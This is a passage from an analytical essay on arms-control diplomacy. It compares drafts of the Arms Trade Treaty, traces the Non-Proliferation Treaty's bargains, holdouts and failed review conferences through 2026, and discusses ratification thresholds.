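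The Assembly adopted the text on 2 April by a recorded vote of 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions. Angola and Cape Verde later said they had meant to vote in favour, which would make it 156 to 3, with 22 abstentions. The United States, which had been the first to stop the text eight months earlier, was one of the resolution's twelve original sponsors. Its chief negotiator, Thomas Countryman, saw no conflict with its 2009 demand for consensus. He said consensus still protected American interests, but a few states that rejected the purpose of a treaty should not be able to block it.

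China, which abstained along with India and Russia, said it did not want to set a precedent that undermined consensus. Dell Higgie, New Zealand's negotiator, told Abramson that many states, "not just the biggest guys", liked the comfort of a veto.

### The two drafts compared

The July 2012 draft and the 2013 text differ less than one might expect after eight months of argument. The table compares United Nations' *The draft of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2012) with the text in United Nations' *Draft decision* (2013), which the Assembly adopted unchanged. The last column names the states that wanted the weaker wording, according to Small Arms Survey, Abramson and Holtom.

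| Subject | July 2012 draft | Text adopted in 2013 | Who wanted it weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | Exporters must license it and assess the risks, but need not record or report it | The same, in an article of its own | United States, Russia |
| When a state must refuse an export | "Overriding risk" of serious violations of the laws of war or human rights, or of terrorism | "Overriding risk" remains, but the list adds organised crime and harm to peace and security | United States |
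| Existing agreements | The treaty does not affect duties under other instruments and cannot be grounds for voiding defence contracts | Duties under other agreements must be consistent with the treaty, and the protection covers defence agreements between parties | India |
| Armed groups | No ban on supplying them | No ban on supplying them | United States, with Britain and France wanting to keep the option in Syria |
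| Gifts and loans | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | China |
| Brokers who arrange sales | Measures "within" national laws | Measures "pursuant to" national laws | Canada |
| Atrocities | No transfer "for the purpose of facilitating" them | No transfer if the state knows the arms would be used in them | |
| Amendments | By consensus | By three-quarters of parties voting, if consensus fails | |
| Ratifications needed | 65 | 50 | |

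The negotiators had made nearly all the concessions by July 2012, and several provisions became stronger afterwards. The most important change was to the ban on sales that contribute to atrocities. The July draft covered only sales made for the purpose of helping atrocities such as genocide, so it would have prohibited very little, because almost no government sells weapons for that purpose. The new version covered sales where the government knows the weapons would be used for atrocities, which it may well know. It dropped an explicit reference to crimes in civil wars but added attacks on civilians.

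The states that wanted the treaty to cover ammunition fully got about half of what they sought. A party must refuse to export ammunition that it knows the buyer will use in atrocities, and it must assess the other risks of a sale. But it need not report the sale, keep a record, take measures against diversion to users the exporter did not approve, or regulate imports. African, Latin American and Caribbean governments had considered ammunition essential because armed groups can use old rifles for decades but need a steady supply of cartridges.

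### What "overriding" means

Most of the states that spoke on the risk test wanted "substantial" in place of "overriding". Small Arms Survey notes that other export agreements usually require states to refuse a sale when the risk is "clear" or misuse is "likely", whereas "overriding" implies a comparison. The word can mean that harm is more likely than not, or that the harm outweighs any benefit the sale would have for peace and security. The United States wanted the treaty to recognise that arms sales could improve security.

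Suppose a government sees a 30 percent chance that a buyer will use its aircraft to bomb civilians, but also believes that the sale will deter an invasion. The majority wanted the treaty to require refusal when there is a "substantial" risk of such a crime. A 30 percent chance is surely substantial, so the government would have to refuse. The treaty instead refers to an "overriding" risk. Switzerland's model declaration on how to read the treaty requires refusal only when harm is more likely than not, so the sale could go ahead. If "overriding" means that the risk outweighs the benefits, the sale could also go ahead, provided the government valued the deterrence highly enough. New Zealand announced that it would read "overriding" as "substantial". The official translations add to the confusion, since the Arabic text refers to a high risk and the Russian one to an absolute risk.

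The July 2012 bargaining had also improved this article. *The ATT* (2012), a commentary on the legal blog Arms Control Law, reports that the conference president's text of 3 July contained no clear duty to refuse an export. It also describes continual discussion during the conference about whether such a treaty would be better or worse than nothing, because approval under a weak test could make a bad sale look respectable.

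### Defence contracts and armed groups

India wanted to stop suppliers from using the treaty to break long-term contracts with it. A clause in the July draft largely met this demand. Acheson (2012), in *Demanding more from an arms trade treaty*, called the clause one of the worst loopholes because it dropped an earlier version's condition that protected obligations be consistent with the treaty's goals. The 2013 text restored that condition. It also changed defence agreements concluded "by" parties to agreements "between" parties. India has not joined the treaty, so the clause does not cover its contracts.

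Reluctant states made conflicting demands about arming non-state groups. The United States opposed a blanket ban, partly to remain free to arm people defending themselves against repressive governments and partly to keep supplying Taiwan, which China claims. Russia, Syria and several other states wanted the ban. Leaving it out helped to win American support but gave three governments their stated reason for blocking the treaty. Negotiators may be unable to satisfy every holdout because some want opposite things.

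### What the large exporters did next

The next table compares what five states asked for with what they did later. The export shares come from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), SIPRI's latest count of major weapons transfers, measured by volume for 2021 to 2025.

| State | What it obtained | Vote in April 2013 | Position in 2026 | Share of world exports |
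|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Overriding" risk, lighter rules on ammunition, no ban on supplying armed groups | For | Signed in 2013, renounced in 2019 | 42% |
| Russia | Lighter rules on ammunition | Abstained | Never signed | 6.8% |
| China | No mention of gifts or loans | Abstained | Party since 2020 | 5.6% |
| Canada | Weak rules on brokers | For | Party | 0.7% |
| India | Protection for defence agreements | Abstained | Never signed | Not among the 25 largest |

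India matters as a buyer, with 8.2 percent of world imports, second only to Ukraine.

Joining would have required little of the United States. Countryman said he saw no law, policy or procedure that the country would need to change. But before the talks had finished, 36 senators, enough to prevent ratification, had backed a resolution against the treaty, saying it threatened the constitutional right to bear arms. The treaty, however, covers only international trade and affirms each state's right to regulate weapons at home.

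On 18 July 2019 the Trump administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party to the treaty. Trump's stated reason, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *How Progressives Enable China’s Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, was that the treaty failed to address irresponsible sales and gave a platform to people who wanted to restrict American ones. The Biden administration did not reverse the decision. Its 2023 policy on arms sales came close to the treaty's standards without mentioning the treaty, according to the Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty at Ten*.

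China joined a year after the American announcement. The Heritage Foundation, which opposed the treaty from the start, says that China joined to save face during the pandemic and kept selling arms to repressive governments. Whatever its motive, China could join without reversing its position on the text, because its stated objection in 2013 was to the way the Assembly adopted the treaty, not to its contents.

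At the annual conference in August 2026, the ATT Secretariat counted 118 parties and 25 signatories that had not ratified, including the United States. Almost all European states are parties, but only 23 percent of Asian states are. None of the five largest arms importers (Ukraine, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Pakistan) has joined.

Nineteen of the 25 largest arms exporters are parties to the treaty. Their shares in the SIPRI figures add up to 42 percent of world exports, the same as the United States has alone. The same 19 states had about 36 percent in 2016 to 2020, but Russia's exports fell by 64 percent in the period of the increase, so the increase is little evidence of the treaty's appeal. States that never signed account for only 8.5 percent of exports by the top 50, according to the secretariat. If the United States had ratified, the treaty would cover more than four-fifths of the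 trade.

### Whether members' exports changed

The treaty requires members to refuse particular sales, not to sell less overall, so the 9.2 percent rise in the total volume of arms transfers between 2016–20 and 2021–25 does not count against it. A good test would compare how an exporter's sales to abusive governments changed after it joined with how those sales changed for similar exporters that stayed out. Even this would be difficult, because governments that already respect human rights are more likely to join.

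Researchers have mostly studied members' rules. In 2019 GCSP, a Geneva institute for security policy, examined the first reports of 58 parties and the laws of 20 states, and deliberately left out decisions on individual sales. It found that parties had generally written the treaty's prohibitions into national law or policy. Exporters used similar or nearly identical criteria for violations of the laws of war and human rights, but differed widely on how to judge a sale's effect on peace and security. The study cannot show how much of this the treaty caused. At least eight regional and multilateral agreements already contained criteria for arms sales, and Jo Adamson, Britain's chief negotiator, said in 2013 that the treaty would not change how her country judged exports.

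The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, credits the treaty with prompting many governments to adopt or improve their controls, but says it is too early to measure the wider effect. Its *The Arms Trade Treaty at 10* criticises the lack of attention to real transfers during the first decade. In August 2026 the Stimson Center, the UN's disarmament research institute and Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, launched what the ATT Research Consortium's *Evaluating the Impact of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026) calls the first comprehensive review of the treaty's influence. Members' own reports provide incomplete evidence. Only 68 percent of members had filed one for 2024 when campaigners analysed them, according to Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), and the treaty allows members to leave out commercially sensitive information.

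China's arms exports allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because China joined the treaty in July 2020, almost exactly between SIPRI's last two periods. Its exports rose by 11 percent from the first period to the second. Pakistan received 61 percent of them, and China was the largest supplier to sub-Saharan Africa. These figures don't suggest a change of policy, but they can't show whether China turned any buyers away.

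The clearest evidence comes from wars in which members kept selling arms. Stohl, of the Stimson Center, called transfers to the countries fighting in Yemen a perfect example of governments putting short-term security ahead of the consequences. Britain, a party from the beginning, was among the suppliers. Impakter's *UN Arms Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade* describes the dispute over its sales to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that British ministers had licensed those sales unlawfully because they had not assessed whether earlier Saudi air strikes broke the laws of war. The ministers made a new assessment and resumed licensing in 2020. Britain's own licensing test at the time, "clear risk", was stricter than the treaty's.

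Germany, another party to the treaty, supplied 31 percent of Israel's imports of major arms in 2021 to 2025, second to the United States with 68 percent, according to SIPRI. Israel received arms throughout the period despite the high civilian death toll in Gaza. The period began almost three years before the war there, so the percentage does not show how much Germany delivered during the war.

In Sudan's civil war, by contrast, George and colleagues identify five states that supplied the army with major weapons, and all five are outside the treaty. They are Belarus, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, the last two of which have signed it. This could mean that members held back, but much of the supply to Sudan is secret, and SIPRI could not identify who armed the army's main opponent. Arming a state at war does not in itself breach the treaty. Ukraine received 24 percent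 of Germany's arms exports, mostly to defend itself against an invasion, and the treaty allows this.

### Members it never got, or a text that others could accept

Supporters of the treaty made their largest concessions to the United States, which signed it, but the next administration renounced the signature. India and Russia also obtained changes but did not sign. An article in Udayavani, an Indian newspaper, argues that the compromises left the treaty too weak to affect exports and that key exporters still have not joined. Small Arms Survey similarly concludes that compromise left few unqualified duties. The treaty requires parties to keep export records for ten years, whereas UN members had promised in 2005 to keep records of small arms transfers for at least twenty.

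The argument for the compromises is that a moderate text is easier to join later. China is the best example, and the only one of the three big abstainers to join. But China had objected to adopting the treaty by vote, and leaving gifts out of the text was a minor concession compared with those made to the United States. The most recent parties (Ecuador, Vanuatu, Colombia, Malawi and Gambia) are not large exporters, so lighter rules for exporters probably did little to attract them.

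Accepting the word "overriding" was a more wasteful concession than omitting armed groups. Britain and France, which together sell 13 percent of the world's major arms, might have stayed out if the treaty had covered armed groups. But most of the states that spoke on "overriding" wanted a stricter word, and European governments already applied a stricter test at home. The treaty lost its central standard in exchange for an American signature that lasted less than six years. The majority might have avoided this concession by deciding in 2009 to vote if consensus failed, but the United States would then have stayed away, and its absence might have discouraged other exporters.

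American pressure no longer explains why the word "overriding" remains in the treaty's risk test. Since December 2020 the parties have been able to amend the treaty by a three-quarters vote, and the United States has no vote. The parties have not removed the word, and according to Udayavani, states are wary of any change to the test.

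## Different duties for different states: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty holds every exporter to the same standard, so the states that wanted a weak standard got one for everyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by contrast, has stricter duties for most members than for the five that may keep nuclear weapons. It is the biggest real-world test of Gilligan's argument that a reluctant state can join on lighter terms without loosening the terms for others.

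### Two superpowers write a draft

Ireland proposed an agreement at the UN in 1958 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons, 2021) reports that the Chinese test in particular made the United States fear that many more states would follow.

The talks took place in Geneva, in a disarmament committee co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. Each proposed its own draft in 1965, and they disagreed mainly about West Germany. The United States was considering a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several allied countries, and the Soviet Union objected to any arrangement that gave Germans shared control of nuclear weapons. The Americans dropped the idea, and late in 1966 the two governments agreed that nuclear states must not hand over weapons, or control of them,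 to anyone. Their wording did not mention the American bombs already stationed in allied countries under American guard, and the Soviet Union did not contest the omission. The two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967 and a joint one in March 1968. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty that June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify, and Hunt's history *The Nuclear Club* calls them "legacy members". The drafters kept places for France and China among the five, although neither wanted to take part in the treaty. France had refused to take its seat in the Geneva committee, and China's communist government did not then represent the country in the UN.

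The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to other countries or help them build any. The other members promise not to acquire them, and they accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (Horovitz and Schneider, 2026) calls these promises the treaty's strategic core. The five gave up very little, since none of them gains from having more nuclear rivals. The restriction also helps them keep influence over their non-nuclear allies.

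### What the other states got for signing

Other governments in Geneva used their leverage before the treaty opened for signature. The table compares the identical drafts of August 1967 with the final text.

| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Final text of 1968 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | A blank article | IAEA inspections, which states may arrange individually or as a group | Western European states that already inspected one another |
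| Peaceful nuclear technology | A right to use it and to share information | Article IV adds equipment and materials, and a duty on states that can help to do so | Mexico, Nigeria and other developing countries |
| Disarmament | A hope in the preamble | Article VI, a duty to pursue negotiations in good faith | Mexico, Sweden and others |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide on an extension | Italy and others |

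These changes left the division between the five and everyone else in place. Article VI sets no date and no number of warheads, although India and others had wanted the nuclear powers to take definite steps. States without a nuclear ally also wanted a guarantee of defence against nuclear attack. The three nuclear powers that supported the treaty offered them a Security Council resolution instead of an article in the treaty.

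The superpowers wanted a permanent treaty but got a 25-year term. That term gave the non-nuclear members more leverage than Article VI did, because the nuclear powers would have to win their support again in 1995. Hunt's doctoral dissertation, *Into the bargain*, rejects the idea that superpower dominance explains the treaty, and the concessions in the table support his view.

An amendment to the treaty needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board, so any one of these states can block a change. No amendment has ever passed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly next to buildings they had visited. Because the inspection article was so hard to amend, governments instead wrote a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each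 state can accept or decline.

### Why a state would give up the bomb

Horovitz and Schneider write that non-nuclear states give up the bomb because they expect their peers to do the same. A simplified example shows how a state's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Each number is how well one state does, given its own choice and its rival's.

| The state's choice | Rival has no bomb | Rival has the bomb |
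|---|---|---|
| Go without | 3 | −3 |
| Build one, with no treaty | 4 | 1 |
| Build one and take a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Go without, but under a nuclear ally's protection | 3 | 0 |

With no treaty, each state does better to build a bomb whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and score 1, although each would score 3 if neither built. If inspections would expose a bomb programme and other governments would impose a penalty of 2, a state whose rival has no bomb does better to go without. But a state whose rival is already armed still builds, because it scores −1 with a bomb and −3 without one, unless an ally protects it.

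American protection explains why some states joined the treaty. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all faced nuclear-armed neighbours, but the United States protected them. India, which never joined, bordered China and had no such ally, and the treaty let China keep its weapons.

Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* also treats proliferation as many local rivalries of this kind. In his model, the superpowers choose a mix of threats and bribes. Some states join on the treaty's ordinary terms, and others also need a private deal. A few would take too much to win over, so the superpowers leave them out and punish them.

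### The holdouts that joined

France abstained in 1968 but said it would behave as if it had signed. China denounced the treaty as a superpower plot. Both stayed out until 1992. France announced its decision to join in June 1991. China followed two months later, when it would otherwise have been the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty, and when its government badly needed respectability after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

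Neither China nor France had to give up any warheads, which is probably the main reason they joined. Membership did place some limits on them. China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme in the early 1980s, and as a member it could no longer do that legally.

South Africa is the more impressive case, because it had to disarm first. It had secretly built six bombs, all after the 1967 cut-off, so it could join only as a non-nuclear state. President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, had the bombs dismantled, and South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991. He told the public about the bombs only in 1993, and inspectors then checked that they were gone.

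The treaty was only one reason South Africa gave up its bombs. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government, which wanted to end its isolation, needed something to offer. It may also have wanted to keep the bombs from its successors. But membership gave South Africa a recognised way to prove that it had changed, and its decision helped to persuade other African states. Tanzania and Zambia, two of the four countries that had voted against the treaty in 1968, joined in the same year as South Africa.

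When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were left with Soviet nuclear missiles on their territory. All three sent the warheads to Russia and joined the treaty as non-nuclear states. Ukraine held out longest, and in return for joining it got the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia pledged to respect its independence and borders. Russia has broken that pledge, and the next government that has to choose between nuclear weapons and written assurances will know it. Horovitz and Schneider report that some observers now think Ukraine was naive.

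### The holdouts that stayed out, and one that left

India took part in the Geneva talks but abstained on the resulting treaty. It objected publicly that the treaty permanently divided the world into countries with the bomb and countries without. It also had a practical objection, because it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and failed to get a firm nuclear guarantee from any of the great powers. Article VI did not address either problem. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied, and tested weapons openly in 1998.

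Pakistan started its nuclear weapons programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and for decades it said it would sign the treaty if India did. The United States threatened and punished Pakistan over the programme, but not consistently. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of research on proliferation, the historian Hal Brands quotes President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, on Pakistan's programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being."

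Israel had probably built its first weapon by the time the treaty opened for signature, but it had not exploded one, so it could have joined only by disarming. It says it might consider joining after a lasting peace in the region. The United States pressed it to sign during the 1960s, but in 1969 President Nixon accepted an understanding that Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one. Macdonald, another reviewer in the forum, writes that when the United States failed to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building nuclear weapons, it tried to persuade each of them to keep the weapons hidden and untested.

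North Korea joined in 1985, largely because the Soviet Union wanted it to, but it delayed inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon concluded that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal and agreed to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

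*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is true, but North Korea probably made plutonium for one or two bombs while it was a member and finished the work after leaving.

Gibbons counts five states as outside the treaty: India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan. South Sudan has never joined and has no nuclear programme, so only the other four, which have nuclear weapons, matter to the treaty's aim. For three of those four, joining would mean destroying weapons they built against a particular enemy, and no government has offered them anything that makes up for that.

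### India buys nuclear technology from outside

Access to nuclear technology was supposed to be a reward for joining the treaty. After India's 1974 test, seven exporting countries set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales. From 1992 the group required any buyer that the treaty didn't recognize as a nuclear-weapon state to accept inspections of all its nuclear plants. India refused, so it could buy almost no nuclear technology.

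In 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to change this. India would divide its reactors into civilian and military ones, open 14 of its 22 to inspectors by 2014, keep the others closed, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. The suppliers' group, which then had 45 members and decided by consensus, had to approve an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. India restated its promise not to test on 5 September 2008, and the objectors dropped their objections the next day under heavy American pressure.

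Supporters of the deal argued that India was never going to disarm, so it was better to have inspectors in most of its reactors than in very few. India had also been careful about exporting nuclear technology, unlike Pakistan, whose chief bomb-maker A. Q. Khan had sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India's government could also argue that it needed electricity, and the Bush administration wanted a partner against China.

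Critics replied that the deal gave India the main material benefit of membership without the main duty. Countries such as South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had accepted full inspections to get the same benefit. India also had little uranium of its own, and its reactors were running well below capacity. Once it could import fuel for its civilian reactors, it could use more domestic uranium in its military ones, so putting the civilian reactors under inspection might indirectly help the military ones.

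The critics have the stronger case, though the damage has been smaller than some of them predicted. Inspecting 14 reactors does little to restrain a country that has eight others outside inspection and an open weapons programme. India accepted no limit on its arsenal, which has grown. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, and from 2009 Pakistan blocked its talks on banning the production of nuclear explosive material, citing the deal. China went on building reactors in Pakistan. But no member left the treaty over the exemption, and India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

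India then applied to join the suppliers' group, but in 2016 China and others refused on the ground that India was not a member of the NPT. The group decides by consensus, so China could block this second exception even though earlier objectors had been pressed into accepting the first.

### Did the treaty slow the spread?

According to Horovitz and Schneider, more than 20 states have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970, and of those only India, North Korea and Pakistan have them today. Many people in the 1960s expected the weapons to spread much further, but the fact that they didn't does not show that the treaty was the reason.

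CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that of 13 statistical studies, six found that treaty membership was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The data are poor. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about when programmes began and ended. Few programmes have succeeded, so recoding a handful of cases can change a study's result.

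The deeper difficulty is that states choose whether to join. Sweden or Ireland may have signed because it did not want the bomb, in which case the treaty changed nothing. Another state may have wanted the bomb, signed under pressure, and then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. A third may have signed under one government and regretted it under the next, but stayed because expelling inspectors would have alarmed other states. All three appear in the data as non-nuclear members, and all three would say they never wanted a weapon.

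A clean test of the treaty's effect would require randomly assigned membership or a comparison with a world that never had the treaty. To get closer to this, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, given its circumstances, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

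This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty worked, but matching can only account for factors that researchers can observe. If governments that secretly want a bomb are less likely to join, some of the gap comes from their wishes and not from the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers the study the most credible answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

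### Enforcement by two rivals

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to explain how the NPT could have had a large effect despite having no court and no automatic penalties. Scholars had described the treaty either as a grand bargain, which most states join because it suits them, or as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers keep others out. Coe and Vaynman argue that it needs to be both. Some states will give up the bomb only under threat, and the superpowers have to threaten them together, because if only one did so, the other could take advantage by befriending the target. Threats are burdensome, so the superpowers can sustain them only if most countries comply without being threatened.

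Someone has to impose the penalty of 2 used in the numbers above, and nobody will do that to 20 states. But if 18 of them are content with inspections of their rivals and some help with reactors, the superpowers can concentrate on the other two.

Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to both superpowers learning that an ally with nuclear weapons is harder to control. The bomb made France more independent of the United States within NATO, and China's programme was part of its split with the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman tested their model on data about how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and the results supported it. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation.

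Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, thinks its explanation of why the superpowers cooperated pays too little attention to the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany, and to the fact that the two sides, now equally able to destroy each other, had reason to keep things as they were. Nuti also thinks that when nonproliferation conflicted with Cold War strategy, strategy took priority, and Pakistan is a good example.

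If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty's wide membership depends on cooperation between great powers that the treaty does not require. This dependence worries Horovitz and Schneider, who say that Russia and China have become more willing to take nuclear risks and in some cases to tolerate proliferation, while the United States has become less willing to lead.

### The 1995 extension and what it cost

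The treaty's 25-year term ran out in 1995. A simple majority could decide on the extension, so no single state had a veto. The United States, Russia and Britain wanted the treaty to become permanent with no conditions. Many non-nuclear states preferred a series of fixed terms, which would have let them ask for progress on disarmament at each renewal.

American officials campaigned hard, approaching member governments thousands of times and arranging flights and hotels so that small Pacific states could send someone to New York to vote. *A subtle call to greatness* describes the American delegation as having outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states, which the two superpowers together had not managed to do during the Cold War.

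Supporters of a permanent treaty had the votes, but a narrow or bitter victory would have weakened it, and the Arab members, led by Egypt, would not support a permanent treaty while Israel stayed outside it. So the conference adopted a package without a vote. It made the treaty permanent, set out principles on disarmament, strengthened the five-yearly review conferences and passed a resolution on the Middle East. The resolution, sponsored by Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, called for a zone in the region free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and urged every state there to join the treaty, without naming Israel.

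When the non-nuclear states agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, they gave up their best leverage, because nobody would need their votes to renew it again. A member can still withdraw on three months' notice, but hardly any want to. The non-nuclear states were left with promises that review conferences could check but could repeat only by consensus.

### Three review conferences without a text

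Members agreed in 2010 to hold a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012, but it never took place. At the 2015 review conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked consensus over a proposal to convene one. Israel was not a member and had no vote, but a holdout can use a consensus rule through an ally that is a member. The General Assembly got around the veto in 2018 by voting to call yearly meetings on the zone, which Israel and the United States have not attended.

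The 2022 review conference also ended without an agreed text, after Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

By April 2026 conditions were worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired in February. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, tried to avoid the usual deadlock by circulating a short, general draft ten days into the four-week conference. According to Horovitz and Schneider, delegations then put their own priorities back in, often in words they knew others would not accept, and each new version contained more of their disagreements.

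On the last day Do offered an eight-page text that he had cut back again. He had deleted or softened passages on the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries, North Korea's weapons, Russian attacks on Ukrainian nuclear plants, and tougher reporting by the five nuclear-weapon states. Many non-nuclear governments resented the changes but were ready to accept the text.

The draft failed over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the Americans insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its sites. Do withdrew the draft on 22 May so that neither country had to veto it in public.

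He called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Horovitz and Schneider disagree, and they have the better evidence. Delegations used their closing speeches to praise the treaty, and nobody walked out. A failed review changes none of the duties that states accepted when they joined. Requiring consensus does much less harm here than in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where members cannot make a new rule without it.

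The failures still harm mostly the non-nuclear states. The last commitments that all members agreed on disarmament date from 2010, and the five nuclear-weapon states can let them fade by not agreeing to repeat them. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that reviews should not focus on such issues. That would make agreement easier, but the Middle East resolution was part of the deal that made the treaty permanent, and Egypt is unlikely to agree that the obligation has lapsed.

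Changing the procedure would not help much either. Members have discussed shorter speeches and clearer mandates since 2022, but Horovitz and Schneider find that nobody wants to give up the veto or the chance to air complaints.

### The like-minded reply of 2017

States that had lost patience with Article VI followed the example of the opponents of landmines and sought a complete ban. They used a vote in the General Assembly to open talks, and in July 2017 they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against. No nuclear-armed state took part, and the United States, Britain and France said they would never join.

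The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also forbids members from letting anyone station them on their territory. The treaty came into force in 2021. By its first review conference, which opened in New York on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they are a majority of the world's countries.

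The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons hold none of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Nearly all of them had already renounced the bomb under the NPT, so the new treaty requires little more of most of them. The mine ban removed millions of weapons because some of its members owned mines, but the nuclear ban can affect arsenals only by changing the minds of governments outside it.

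*Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the nuclear ban treaty's review conference adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. Six months earlier, 130 delegations at NPT talks in the same city had failed to agree on an eight-page text. Both meetings required consensus, but the ban treaty has no nuclear powers among its parties, so nobody objected to a passage condemning "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", which *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes. The nuclear powers would have struck that passage out of any NPT text.

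The parties found it harder to agree on commitments that would cost them money. They decided to set up a mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing, but put off creating an international trust fund to pay for it. The countries that caused most of that harm have not joined the treaty, so they have no duty to contribute.

So far, the ban has not caused the split in the NPT that some diplomats feared. No state has left the NPT for the ban, and Horovitz and Schneider think the quarrel over nuclear inequality polarises the debate without threatening the NPT's survival. Countries that rely on American nuclear protection would have to give it up to join the ban, and no NATO member has done so.

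## Ratification thresholds and the cost of staying out

A treaty adopted by vote must still be ratified before it enters into force. In September 1996 the General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which India had blocked in Geneva. But the treaty could not enter into force until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

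### Three ways to set a threshold

An entry-into-force threshold reassures early members that they won't be restraining themselves alone. Negotiators can require a set number of ratifications, ratification by every state on a list, ratification by states that account for a given share of the activity they want to control, or a combination of these. The details of the four weapons treaties in the table come mainly from *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the test-ban talks by a disarmament researcher who followed them in Geneva.

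| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (tests in the air, in space and under water) | 1963 | United States, United Kingdom, Soviet Union | Under three months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | The same three and any 40 others | 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) | 1987 | Any 11, with at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 | 15 months |
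| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Any 65 | Just over four years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force |

If a treaty takes effect after a set number of ratifications, it may start without the states that matter most. If it requires ratification by a list of named states, each of them has a veto. A threshold based on states' share of the regulated activity gives large states more weight than small ones, but under the Montreal Protocol's rule, a country could keep the treaty from taking effect on its own only if it used more than a third of the controlled chemicals.

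A ratification threshold can also put pressure on a large state. As the Chemical Weapons Convention neared the 65 ratifications it needed to take effect, the Clinton administration told the US Senate that if the treaty started without the United States, Americans would miss out on important posts and decisions. The Senate approved it in April 1997, just before it took effect.

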